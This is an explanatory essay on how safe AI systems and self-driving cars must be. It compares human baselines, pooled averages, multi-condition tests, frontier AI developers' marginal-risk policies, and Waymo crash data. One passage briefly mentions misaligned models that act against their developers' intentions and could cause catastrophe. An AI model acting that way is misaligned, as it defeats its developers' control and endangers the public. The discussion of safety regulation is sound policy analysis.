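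Article 9 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts. Automated cars fall under separate vehicle rules. The same regulation set 2 December 2026 as the start date for a narrower ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Developers of general image tools must take reasonable and adequate measures to prevent such images where they are foreseeable. According to a recital explaining the ban, adequacy depends on the state of the art and on whether the measures work. A developer cannot avoid the ban by arguing that people with editing software would produce more of these images.

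### The "double standard" objection

Some philosophers think it is unfair, or at least irrational, to demand more of machines than of people. The most detailed version of this objection is about explanations rather than safety. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that regulators want AI systems to be transparent in a way that people are not. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but these may be rationalisations, and nobody can inspect the process in the judge's brain. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people want explanations from algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (reported in Young, 2022).

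Zerilli and colleagues think the required level of transparency should depend on the stakes of a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. They criticise a House of Lords committee that was prepared to delay the use of deep neural networks in important decisions until they could produce full explanations of their outputs. They fear such rules would keep the most capable systems out of the fields that could gain most from them.

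But Zerilli and colleagues make an exception that covers much of the fixability argument. If AI could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, they think stricter rules designed to bring out its best would probably be justified. They ask why, apart from efficiency, anyone would adopt a system no more accurate or fair than a person. They also expect most bias in machines to be easier to overcome than human prejudice. Their objection is therefore strongest against demands for explanations that add little to safety or fairness, and much weaker against demands to fix a known fault.

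*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a double standard even for transparency. Its example is the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. One could explain the crash by saying the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing, but to prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design depended on one sensor.

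Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that we can design algorithms as we like but cannot easily rewire brains, so we bear more responsibility for what algorithms decide and should hold them to higher standards by default. The default allows exceptions, for example when it would prevent a powerful but opaque system from achieving a breakthrough.

Their argument that control brings responsibility applies to safety as well, but it leaves out the cost of prevention. A developer may be able to change any part of a system and still find that a particular change costs more than it is worth. Employers also have some control over people's work, through training, equipment and working hours. The Hand formula accounts for both points. It weighs the stakes, which Zerilli and colleagues want considered, against the cost of prevention, and it applies the same test whether a person or a machine causes the harm.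 Under this test, software faces stricter demands only where it is cheaper to correct.

Some faults are no easier to correct in software than in people. Zerilli and colleagues cite research showing that common definitions of fairness conflict, and that satisfying them can reduce public safety. The conflict is mathematical, so it limits judges as much as algorithms. A developer can choose which definition to satisfy but cannot satisfy them all.

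In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill gives a different reason for holding AI to a stricter standard. We cannot see inside other people's minds, but those minds are fairly uniform, and we have long experience of how they fail. AI systems differ from one another, change quickly and may fail in ways that no person would. Hill would apply the same standard to a new kind of human whose minds were as varied and unpredictable, so AI is not held to it merely for being a machine.

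Hill's argument does not depend on corrections being easy, and it raises a problem for the fixability argument because every correction changes the system that people have been getting used to. A developer that updates its software every week can remove faults quickly, but its users have less time to learn how the current version fails.

### A standard that keeps moving

A developer may also object that it can never know whether it has complied, because the best achievable standard keeps rising. New AI models appear every few months, so a regulator who insisted on the best achievable system could always find a reason to wait for the next one.

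At any given time, however, the developer has to make only a limited number of corrections. In the example above, suppose that after the $2 million correction the next best one costs $4 million and prevents five injuries a year. In the first year it would cost $800,000 per injury prevented, which is more than the $500,000 that preventing an injury is worth, so the developer can stop. If better tools later halve the price to $2 million, the cost falls to $400,000 per injury and the developer has to make the correction. The same reasoning applied to tug owners. Hand noted that a suitable radio could "now" be had at small cost, and his reasoning would not have required one before then. Doctors and lawyers also have to keep up with new knowledge, and Zerilli and colleagues compare compulsory software updates with the continuing education these professionals must complete.

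Lawmakers can make the standard more predictable by setting a date for the comparison. Under the Restatement, the alternative design must have been available when the product was sold, so an improvement invented a year later does not make the earlier design defective. Article 9 requires developers to review their risk management regularly for as long as the system exists. A regulator could combine the two approaches, judging a system at launch by the corrections available at that time and requiring the developer to make later ones as updates, so that users get them before a new system is released.

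Even with a fixed date, the developer usually knows more than the regulator about what a correction would cost, and has a reason to exaggerate. It may also prefer not to look for faults if it only has to correct those it knows about. Article 9 partly addresses this by covering reasonably foreseeable risks as well as known ones, and by requiring developers to use data gathered after release. An outside auditor with access to the system could check further.

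Transition rules can also discourage improvement. Under the 2026 regulation, most high-risk systems already on the market when the new requirements take effect will have to meet them only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs do not change. For other systems, a developer that redesigns an old product to make it safer could have to meet all the new requirements, while a competitor that leaves its product alone would avoid them.

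## Standards that combine several tests or move over time

Some proposals reject the choice between a human baseline and a best achievable standard. In *Reasonable AI*, the law professor Diamantis (2025) would compare an AI system with the average of all the people and machines that do the same activity. Koopman and Widen would require a system to pass several tests at once. Some developers of the most capable AI models take their rivals' models into account, which can loosen a standard over time.

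### Diamantis's pooled rate

In an ordinary negligence case, a jury usually decides how much care a reasonably prudent person would have taken, although Lawfare explains that a statute such as a traffic law can settle this in advance. Diamantis finds no obvious equivalent of that person for algorithms. Comparing them with people sets the bar too low, because AI can and should do better at many tasks, and there are often too few other algorithms to compare them with. Diamantis would therefore call an algorithm negligent if it causes injury more often than the average for all actors, human and AI, engaged in the same type of conduct. This resembles the French GAMAB rule, with that average as the reference system.

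Suppose human drivers injure 100 people per 100 million miles, automated car A injures 60, and a newer automated car B injures 20. The pooled rate is the average of the three, weighted by the miles each drives.

| Human share of miles | Share of A | Share of B | Pooled rate | Does A pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | 0% | 99.2 | yes |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 84 | yes |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 64 | yes |
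| 30% | 30% | 40% | 56 | no |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 32 | no |

Car A fails in the end without having become any worse. If people drive a share *p* of the miles and B drives a share *q*, the pooled rate exceeds A's rate by

*p* × (100 − 60) − *q* × (60 − 20) = 40(*p* − *q*),

so A starts to fail once B drives more miles than people do. A's own share cancels out. If B injured 40 people instead of 20, it would have to drive twice as many miles as people before A failed.

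In the fourth row, whether A makes the roads safer depends on what its passengers would otherwise use, which a pooled average does not measure. For every 100 million miles of traffic, A drives 30 million and injures 18 people. If its maker withdrew it to avoid liability and its passengers went back to driving themselves, they would injure 30. If they switched to B, the number would fall to 6. So in this case Diamantis is not quite right that this standard encourages firms to release all the algorithms that make us safer overall, and no others.

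A system with no AI rivals faces a much weaker test, the human baseline. The pooled rate lies between its own rate and the human rate, so the system passes whenever it does at least as well as people. This gives a first entrant a usable standard, but the standard never tightens while the entrant has no AI rivals. If A drove 95% of all miles and its rate rose from 60 to 90, the pooled rate would rise to 90.5 and A would still pass.

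The pooled rate also does not account for how cheaply a developer could have prevented an injury. If every automated car has the same easily fixed fault, it raises the average too, so a car with an average record passes. Hand refused to let the tugboat industry set its own standard in this way. An injured person could still sue over a defective design under product liability law, unless the new rule replaced that law too.

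A small difference in the rate can decide who pays for every injury. Suppose A's fleet drives a billion miles a year and injures 600 people, at an average cost of $500,000. If the pooled rate drops from 61 to 59, the maker's bill rises from nothing to $300 million. Chance alone could move the yearly count between about 550 and 650, so even a year of data from a fleet this large could not show whether its true rate was above or below the pooled rate.

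A newcomer has far less data. Over 10 million miles, a car as safe as A would injure 6 people on average, but it has about a 4% chance of injuring more than 10 and failing through bad luck. A car that is worse than human drivers, at 120 injuries per 100 million miles, has about a 35% chance of passing.

In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, the professor says American states already collect much of the necessary data. This is true of road accidents, but nobody keeps a comparable count of injuries caused by bad legal advice or careless bookkeeping.

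Even on the roads, a company could improve its result by choosing which driving counts as the same type of conduct. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest, the Turnpike. A fleet that stayed on roads like the Turnpike could beat the state average without driving well.

The human part of the pool changes too, because people buy safer cars. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, a study published by Waymo, the company's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars built between 2018 and 2021. These figures imply that drivers of the newer cars had roughly a fifth fewer of these claims than drivers overall.

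Diamantis told Corporate Crime Reporter that a company would not be liable if its car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided the car caused fewer accidents than the current baseline. Many people would find this consequence hard to accept.

### Koopman and Widen's conditions

Koopman and Widen reject this kind of exemption and would hold the manufacturer responsible when its car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian. They treat a positive risk balance as one of six conditions for acceptable safety.

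They also make that balance harder to achieve, by requiring a comparison with similar vehicles in similar conditions. Without that requirement, the benefit of another safety feature can hide poor driving by the computer. Suppose older cars cause 100 deaths over a given distance, new cars with automatic emergency braking cause 80 when people drive them, and the same new cars cause 90 when the computer drives. The manufacturer can say that its automated cars are 10% safer than the average car, even though switching on the automation makes them more dangerous. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall, which estimated that early adopters of one automation feature had an 11% higher crash rate with it on than with it off.

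One test is whether self-driving cars shift risk onto vulnerable groups, such as pedestrians, children, road workers and people with darker skin. A 2020 European Commission ethics report recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk, and Britain has drafted a principle on the same subject. Koopman and Widen also apply the test over time, arguing that a company that deploys immature cars to make later ones safer transfers risk from future road users to present ones. The early launch in RAND's study avoids this objection only if the first cars are safer than human drivers.

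They suggest a similar limit for when a car cannot avoid hurting someone. The car may reduce the harm, but it may not steer into anyone who was not already in danger. For example, it could not swerve away from a tree if that meant hitting a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They admit that this rule probably does not minimise deaths, but think it defensible until people agree on a better one.

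**No negligent driving.** Computer drivers should almost never do what would count as negligence in a person. They should also drive defensively, because otherwise a company can improve its record by blaming others. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that brake so unexpectedly that they are rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars. The driver behind would usually be legally at fault, so the robotaxis could have a perfect record on at-fault crashes. Koopman and Widen would therefore require computer drivers to do better than people on both at-fault crashes and total crashes.

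**Engineering standards.** An assessor can check before launch whether a manufacturer followed the industry's own safety standards. American regulators have not required carmakers to follow them. Koopman and Widen answer the complaint that standards stifle innovation by arguing that the relevant ones prescribe methods for finding and reducing hazards but leave the choice of technology open.

**Regulation of specific risks.** American regulators order recalls for unreasonable risks, such as cars rolling through stop signs, while British regulators require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Regulators in both countries consider whether a manufacturer should have reduced a particular risk further, whatever the car's overall record. This adds part of the best achievable standard to the list of tests.

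But it cannot replace the comparison with people. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city in which every automated car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The roads could become much more dangerous without any identifiable defect that would justify a recall.

**Fairness.** Koopman and Widen ask whether companies may test prototypes in poor areas, where injured residents would probably receive less compensation, and whether they may keep crash locations secret. They also object to blaming the nearest person for a system's faults. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its tracking software was defective, Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking, and investigators found serious failings in the company's safety culture. The test driver, who was reportedly looking at a phone, received probation for endangerment,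 while prosecutors did not charge the company.

In the later essay, Koopman insists that a good result on one condition cannot make up for failing another. Suppose robotaxis eliminated all other road deaths but tripled pedestrian deaths from their 2022 level of 7,522. About 22,600 people would die each year, far fewer than the present total of about 40,000, but under this rule the cars would still be unacceptable. Once a system meets every condition, though, Koopman sees no reason to wait for perfection. These conditions are therefore stricter than a human baseline, but they do not require every reasonable reduction in total deaths.

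Koopman adds the condition that automated cars should not increase transport deaths per head of population. If robotaxis caused 20% fewer deaths per mile but cheap rides made people travel 30% more, deaths would rise by 4%. A reader commenting on the essay replies that the extra trips also have value, so a regulator would have to weigh their benefits against the additional deaths. That would reintroduce the kind of trade-off Koopman wants to avoid.

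A standard with several conditions is harder to game than one based on a single average, but testing it takes more data. Pedestrians account for roughly a fifth of American road deaths, so a company would need more than 1.4 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show that its cars were no deadlier to pedestrians than human drivers. Showing the same for road deaths overall would take about 270 million miles without a death. A regulator that instead checks each group for signs of harm will raise false alarms. If it checks 20 groups and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a car exactly as safe as human drivers for every group has a 64% chance of failing at least one check, assuming the checks are independent.

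The first company to enter the market can meet all of these conditions without having any peers, because each condition either compares it with people or concerns its own conduct. But Koopman notes that no company yet has enough data for a credible conclusion about its death rate. At launch, a regulator would have to rely mostly on engineering standards, obedience to traffic rules and the absence of known defects, all of which it can check without waiting for data on deaths.

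*Ten Times Safer*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, defends a different combination, in which one of several tests requires a tenfold gain in safety. It argues that if Waymo's figures are real, this test would only prevent Waymo from getting worse, and that a regulator has set the right standard when some systems can meet it and others cannot. By the insurance study's figures, Waymo would pass on injury claims, where its cars are 12.5 times as safe as drivers overall, but fail on property damage claims, where an 88% reduction makes them only about 8 times as safe. A standard set by the leading company's current results would also keep out a newcomer that was five times as safe as people, which is the drawback RAND warned about.

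### Marginal risk and rivals' models

The most capable AI models could help someone build a biological weapon, a harm for which no useful human failure rate exists. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, originally used an absolute limit. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it promised that, whatever other developers did, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), drops that unconditional promise.

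Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now both include marginal risk in their policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause on reducing safeguards soon afterward. In May 2026, the company confirmed that the framework remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

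The clause makes most sense when models are substitutes. Suppose malicious users make 1,000 attempts to get help with a weapon and always choose the model that is easiest to abuse. Two careful developers would each let 1 attempt through, while a careless one would let 10 through, so all the attempts go to the careless developer's model and 10 succeed. If one careful developer relaxes its safeguards until 9 would get through, the total is still 10, so the change adds no risk. The other careful developer can then do the same.

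But if the careless developer later fixes its model, 9 attempts still succeed, whereas only 1 would have succeeded if the others had kept their safeguards. A baseline drifts in this way when each change looks harmless compared with the worst model available, even though together the changes make the original problem much harder to correct.

The argument does not work for harm that a model causes by itself, because those risks add up. If three developers' models each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is about 3%, and a fourth such model raises it to almost 4%. OpenAI's framework distinguishes malicious users from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, but its marginal-risk clause does not make this distinction. The condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from relaxing safeguards against misalignment,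 provided the company applies it separately to that kind of harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that "reality does not grade on a curve", while acknowledging that other companies share many of OpenAI's faults.

Anthropic gives a different reason for considering rivals. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic says in its policy that this has not yet happened. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it relies on this marginal-risk argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it must also publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison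 affected its decision. When the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

Rivals can also raise Anthropic's standard. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to do so. This is close to Hand's view of the tugboat radios, though Anthropic does not promise to delay a model until it has matched the safeguard.

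Diamantis's standard and OpenAI's clause both depend on what other developers do. Diamantis's standard requires an algorithm to match the average, while OpenAI's clause only requires OpenAI to stay ahead of a careless rival. A careless newcomer can also loosen Diamantis's standard by raising the pooled rate. If people, A and B each drove 20% of the miles and a new car that injured 90 people per 100 million miles drove the remaining 40%, the pooled rate would be 72 and A would pass again. But the newcomer would have to pay for the injuries it caused, which neither company's policy can require of a careless rival. Having to pay gives the newcomer's maker a reason to improve or leave the market.

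Marginal risk is also hard for an outsider to check. A developer needs to know how well its rivals' safeguards work, but rivals keep many of the details secret, and the developer benefits from judging those safeguards weak. OpenAI relies partly on public evidence about other companies' safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its commitments about competitors applies. GovAI, a research organisation, worries in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But it thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises that a company won't keep.

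A marginal-risk policy does not force a company to lower its standards when its rivals do. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

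Marginal risk is strictest for a developer with no peers, because it can't argue that a rival's model already poses similar risk. Anthropic's policy explicitly sets a stricter rule for when the company is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment until it does. That duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under Diamantis's standard, by contrast, the first developer only has to match people, and later developers may have to do much better.

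## Which human driver counts, and can the comparison be measured?

Road vehicles are the fullest test of a human baseline because people and machines do the same task on the same streets, and crashes are recorded for both. Lawmakers have still had to decide which human driver the cars must match, and researchers have had to work out how often that driver crashes. Britain has written its choice into law, but most of the evidence comes from American cities and is about a different driver from the one Britain chose.

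### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles, which ministers use when deciding whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. The statement's two aims under the Act are that authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads should be safer with the cars than without them.

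Automated cars can match a careful human driver without reducing the total number of injuries. Suppose that over the same distance, average drivers injure 100 people, careful drivers injure 60, and automated cars also injure 60. If the automated cars replace average drivers mile for mile, injuries fall by 40%. But if they replace only careful drivers, injuries stay the same, and any extra trips people make because the cars are convenient will raise the total.

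Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission spent four years reviewing the law. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation paper on the draft principles, lists the three standards they considered:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, meaning one for which the driver is to blame
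- safer overall than the average human driver

The average driver is a lower standard than the careful driver, and it is the only one of the three standards that ordinary crash statistics measure directly. The fault standard excludes crashes that other people cause, even when the automated car's odd driving provoked them.

Everyone who responded to the commissions wanted automated cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about any more specific standard, and the commissions left the choice to ministers. The previous government then proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported this and 39% opposed it.

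### Why ministers went no higher

The Act would allow a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver. In June 2026 ministers proposed matching that driver as a minimum. They argue that nobody has defined a higher standard in a way a regulator could measure. A higher standard would also go beyond international rules, and they expect that to slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits.

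The argument about delay is the same as RAND's. Its strength depends on how long the delay would last and how much safer the later cars would be, and the consultation paper estimates neither. The argument about definitions also applies to the proposed standard, because an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving.

Some people had suggested a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Ministers rejected this for now. British trials of self-driving cars are too small to give statistically significant results in the next few years, crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Collision figures are also available only once the cars are in use, which is too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

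The shortage of data is severe for deaths. About 1,600 people a year die on British roads over roughly 330 billion vehicle miles, a death rate less than half the American one. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 620 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no deadlier than the average British driver, and more to show that they matched a careful one. Testing against a target for minor collisions would take far fewer miles, so the objection about sample size is weaker there.

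The draft instead contains ten principles about behaviour, such as that a car should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and stay within its design limits. Examiners can test much of this before launch, and the agency that runs British driving tests has already helped adapt its framework for automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact definition for automated lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

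Ministers infer that cars which behave like careful drivers will, as a group, be as safe as careful drivers. This inference works fairly well for people, because someone who drives well in a short test can usually cope with situations the examiner never showed them. An automated car could pass the same test and still fail to recognise construction workers, like the car Burton described.

Two of the principles address problems that a good average can hide. The first is that developers should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, much as Koopman and Widen propose. The second is that comparisons with human drivers should use similar places and circumstances, and drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules. Most published crash comparisons would not meet the second principle.

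### What respondents objected to

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises 80 responses to the call for evidence and includes many of the objections. Some respondents thought the careful driver was too low a standard. They thought it implied that the government accepted the current number of deaths, and that it was unambitious for machines that can detect more than people and do not get distracted. They also doubted that the public would accept cars only as safe as a good driver. Several pointed out that people already expect more of railways and airlines than of motorists.

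Others suggested changing the test over time. Before launch, a regulator would check whether the developer had followed good design, testing and safety practices. It would compare the cars with human drivers later, once the cars had driven far enough for their crash rate to be measured. Some manufacturers wanted to drop the comparison and rely on the safety evidence that international rules require.

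Some respondents listed fleet-wide learning as part of a higher standard. Ministers left software updates and shared lessons out of the principles because they can require both as conditions of authorisation. A British developer could therefore have to keep improving its cars after launch, even though the standard for entry stays at the human level.

Another suggestion was to reassess the standard regularly. The government aims to cut deaths and serious injuries on British roads by 65% by 2035. If it succeeds, a car that only matched the careful driver of 2026 might be more dangerous than the average driver of 2035.

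The consultation closed on 9 September. ITS UK, a transport technology industry body, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The Institute of the Motor Industry objects that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the cars, according to Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026). When MPs debated the subject on 25 November, the principles were still in draft and the government had not published its response. Parliament must approve the final version, and the department expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half of 2027.

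### International and American rules

A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Britain, the European Union, China, Japan, Canada and the United States among their supporters. The British government expects the UN regulation to take effect in early 2027, although UN News reported that this would happen in about a month.

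As a "general concept", the regulation requires automated cars to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The cars must also be free from unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the car is safe enough).

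Proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would give manufacturers a lot of freedom in choosing the human driver. They would explain how they define that driver and apply the definition. They could use a model of a reference driver, a list of behaviours, or both, and no approach would be presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard while defining the human driver differently, and one that assumed slower reactions would have an easier target.

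An earlier, narrower UN rule from 2021 is more exact. It covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the rule supplies two models for separating preventable from unpreventable situations in three types of motorway event. The car must avoid a crash in the preventable ones. This gives an approval authority a definite test, but writing such a model for every situation on a city street would be hard.

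The United States supported the new UN rules, but they become American law only if federal regulators adopt them. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In June 2025 it raised the reporting threshold, so companies no longer have to report every slight contact. Companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drive, so federal regulators can count crashes but often cannot calculate a crash rate.

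### The insurance institute's study

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which allowed the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or under manual driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. This left 736 crashes involving several companies' cars.

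Human drivers do not report most minor bumps, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They tried to ignore damage to expensive sensors, which ordinary cars do not have. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They judged only 22% of the crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable.

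Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Chance alone could plausibly have put Waymo's count between about 49 and 82, which would make its rate between 60% and 76% lower.

The results varied widely between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Phoenix had the most Waymo miles and the best result, so the overall reduction would probably have been smaller if more of the driving had been in San Francisco.

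The study also addresses Koopman and Widen's worry about robotaxis that brake unexpectedly. Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

### Road type, reporting and severity

These percentages depend on several choices about what to compare. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, so Teoh and colleagues left freeways out of the human figures too. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on freeways, and drive equally far on each, so their average is 2.5. A robotaxi that stays on city streets and has 3 crashes per million miles has a crash rate 25% lower than people's on those streets, but 20% higher than their average across both kinds of road.

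The study could not match driving conditions exactly, because the human figures cover all times of day and whole urban areas, while robotaxis go where passengers want them. If Waymo drove mostly in the busiest parts of San Francisco, it faced harder conditions than the drivers in the comparison, which would make its result there look worse. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may also explain the smaller gap.

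Differences in reporting matter even more. Over half of American crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes and report 50, while robotaxis have 40 over the same distance and report them all. The robotaxis have 60% fewer crashes, but only 20% fewer reported crashes.

In the IIHS data, the choice of which crashes to count reverses the result. The researchers judged between 17% and 19% of the crashes in Waymo's category to be reportable, so the 64 they counted came from roughly 350 reports. Counting them all would give about 7 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would seem to crash about 70% more often than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their method is subjective. But they would have had to count about 203 crashes, not 64, for Waymo's rate to match the human one, and a few doubtful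 cases could not cause an error that large.

Waymo's researchers have instead added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. This assumes that the crashes people fail to report resemble the minor ones that companies do report, which is hard to check.

Counting only crashes that cause injuries or set off an airbag avoids some of the reporting problem. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, and Waymo's own figures from September 2026, which cover 271 million miles, show 82% fewer. The two results come from different methods and periods, so their agreement is good evidence of a large advantage over the average driver. They are not fully independent, though, because both rely on mileage that Waymo supplied.

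### Comparing Waymo with a careful driver

The human crash rate in the IIHS study includes drunk, distracted and speeding drivers. Comparing Waymo's cars with that rate can show that they are safer than the average driver. But the standard in British law is a careful driver, and nobody has measured the crash rate of careful drivers on the same streets.

Suppose careless and impaired driving accounts for 10% of miles and 40% of crashes. Careful driving then accounts for 90% of miles and 60% of crashes, so its crash rate is two thirds of the average. To show how much the choice of human driver matters, the table applies this invented figure to the IIHS results, along with a stricter one in which careful drivers crash half as often as average.

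| City | Against the average driver | Careful driver at two thirds of the average rate | Careful driver at half the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 64% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 57% fewer | 42% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | about equal | 30% more |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% more | 56% more | 108% more |
| All four | 68% fewer | 52% fewer | 36% fewer |

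In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo passes whichever human driver it is compared with. In San Francisco, the choice of driver could decide whether it passes, so a regulator there needs a more precise standard than "better than human".

### Waymo's always attentive driver

Waymo has tried to make up for the lack of data on careful drivers by simulating a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the source of danger. Researchers reconstruct a dangerous situation, estimate when such a driver would recognise the danger and start to react, and calculate whether braking or swerving would have prevented a crash. If not, they calculate the speed of the impact.

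In 2022 Waymo's researchers applied the attentive-driver model to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 simulations where another road user created the danger, the modeled driver avoided 10 collisions (62.5%) and Waymo's software avoided 12 (75%). A difference of two collisions is too small to show which is better in general, but the attentive driver is a much higher standard than the average driver.

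Waymo used the model again after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child, who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car, suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that according to the model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

This comparison starts when the child appears, with both drivers already travelling at 17 mph. A careful driver might have been going more slowly past a school with children about and a car blocking the view. At an assumed braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the simulated driver would have travelled about 1.3 metres while slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph. A driver going 12 mph would have needed about 2 metres to stop, but with the same reaction time would have covered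 less ground before braking. That driver would have stopped before reaching the child if the reaction took more than about a third of a second, as people's reactions normally do.

A driver can therefore be attentive without being careful. The model measures how well a driver responds to danger, while the British principles also require a car to anticipate it. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Waymo's car had been cautious enough so close to a school, and the independent National Transportation Safety Board opened its own. Even if Waymo is right that its car reacted better than a person would have, the car could still have been going too fast.

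### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are the outcome people care about most and the hardest to compare. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate matches that of human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

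Waymo's 271 million miles come close to that distance, but they include at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. The Waymo was not to blame, but human death rates also include crashes that involve blameless drivers, so a fair comparison has to either count or exclude such crashes for both.

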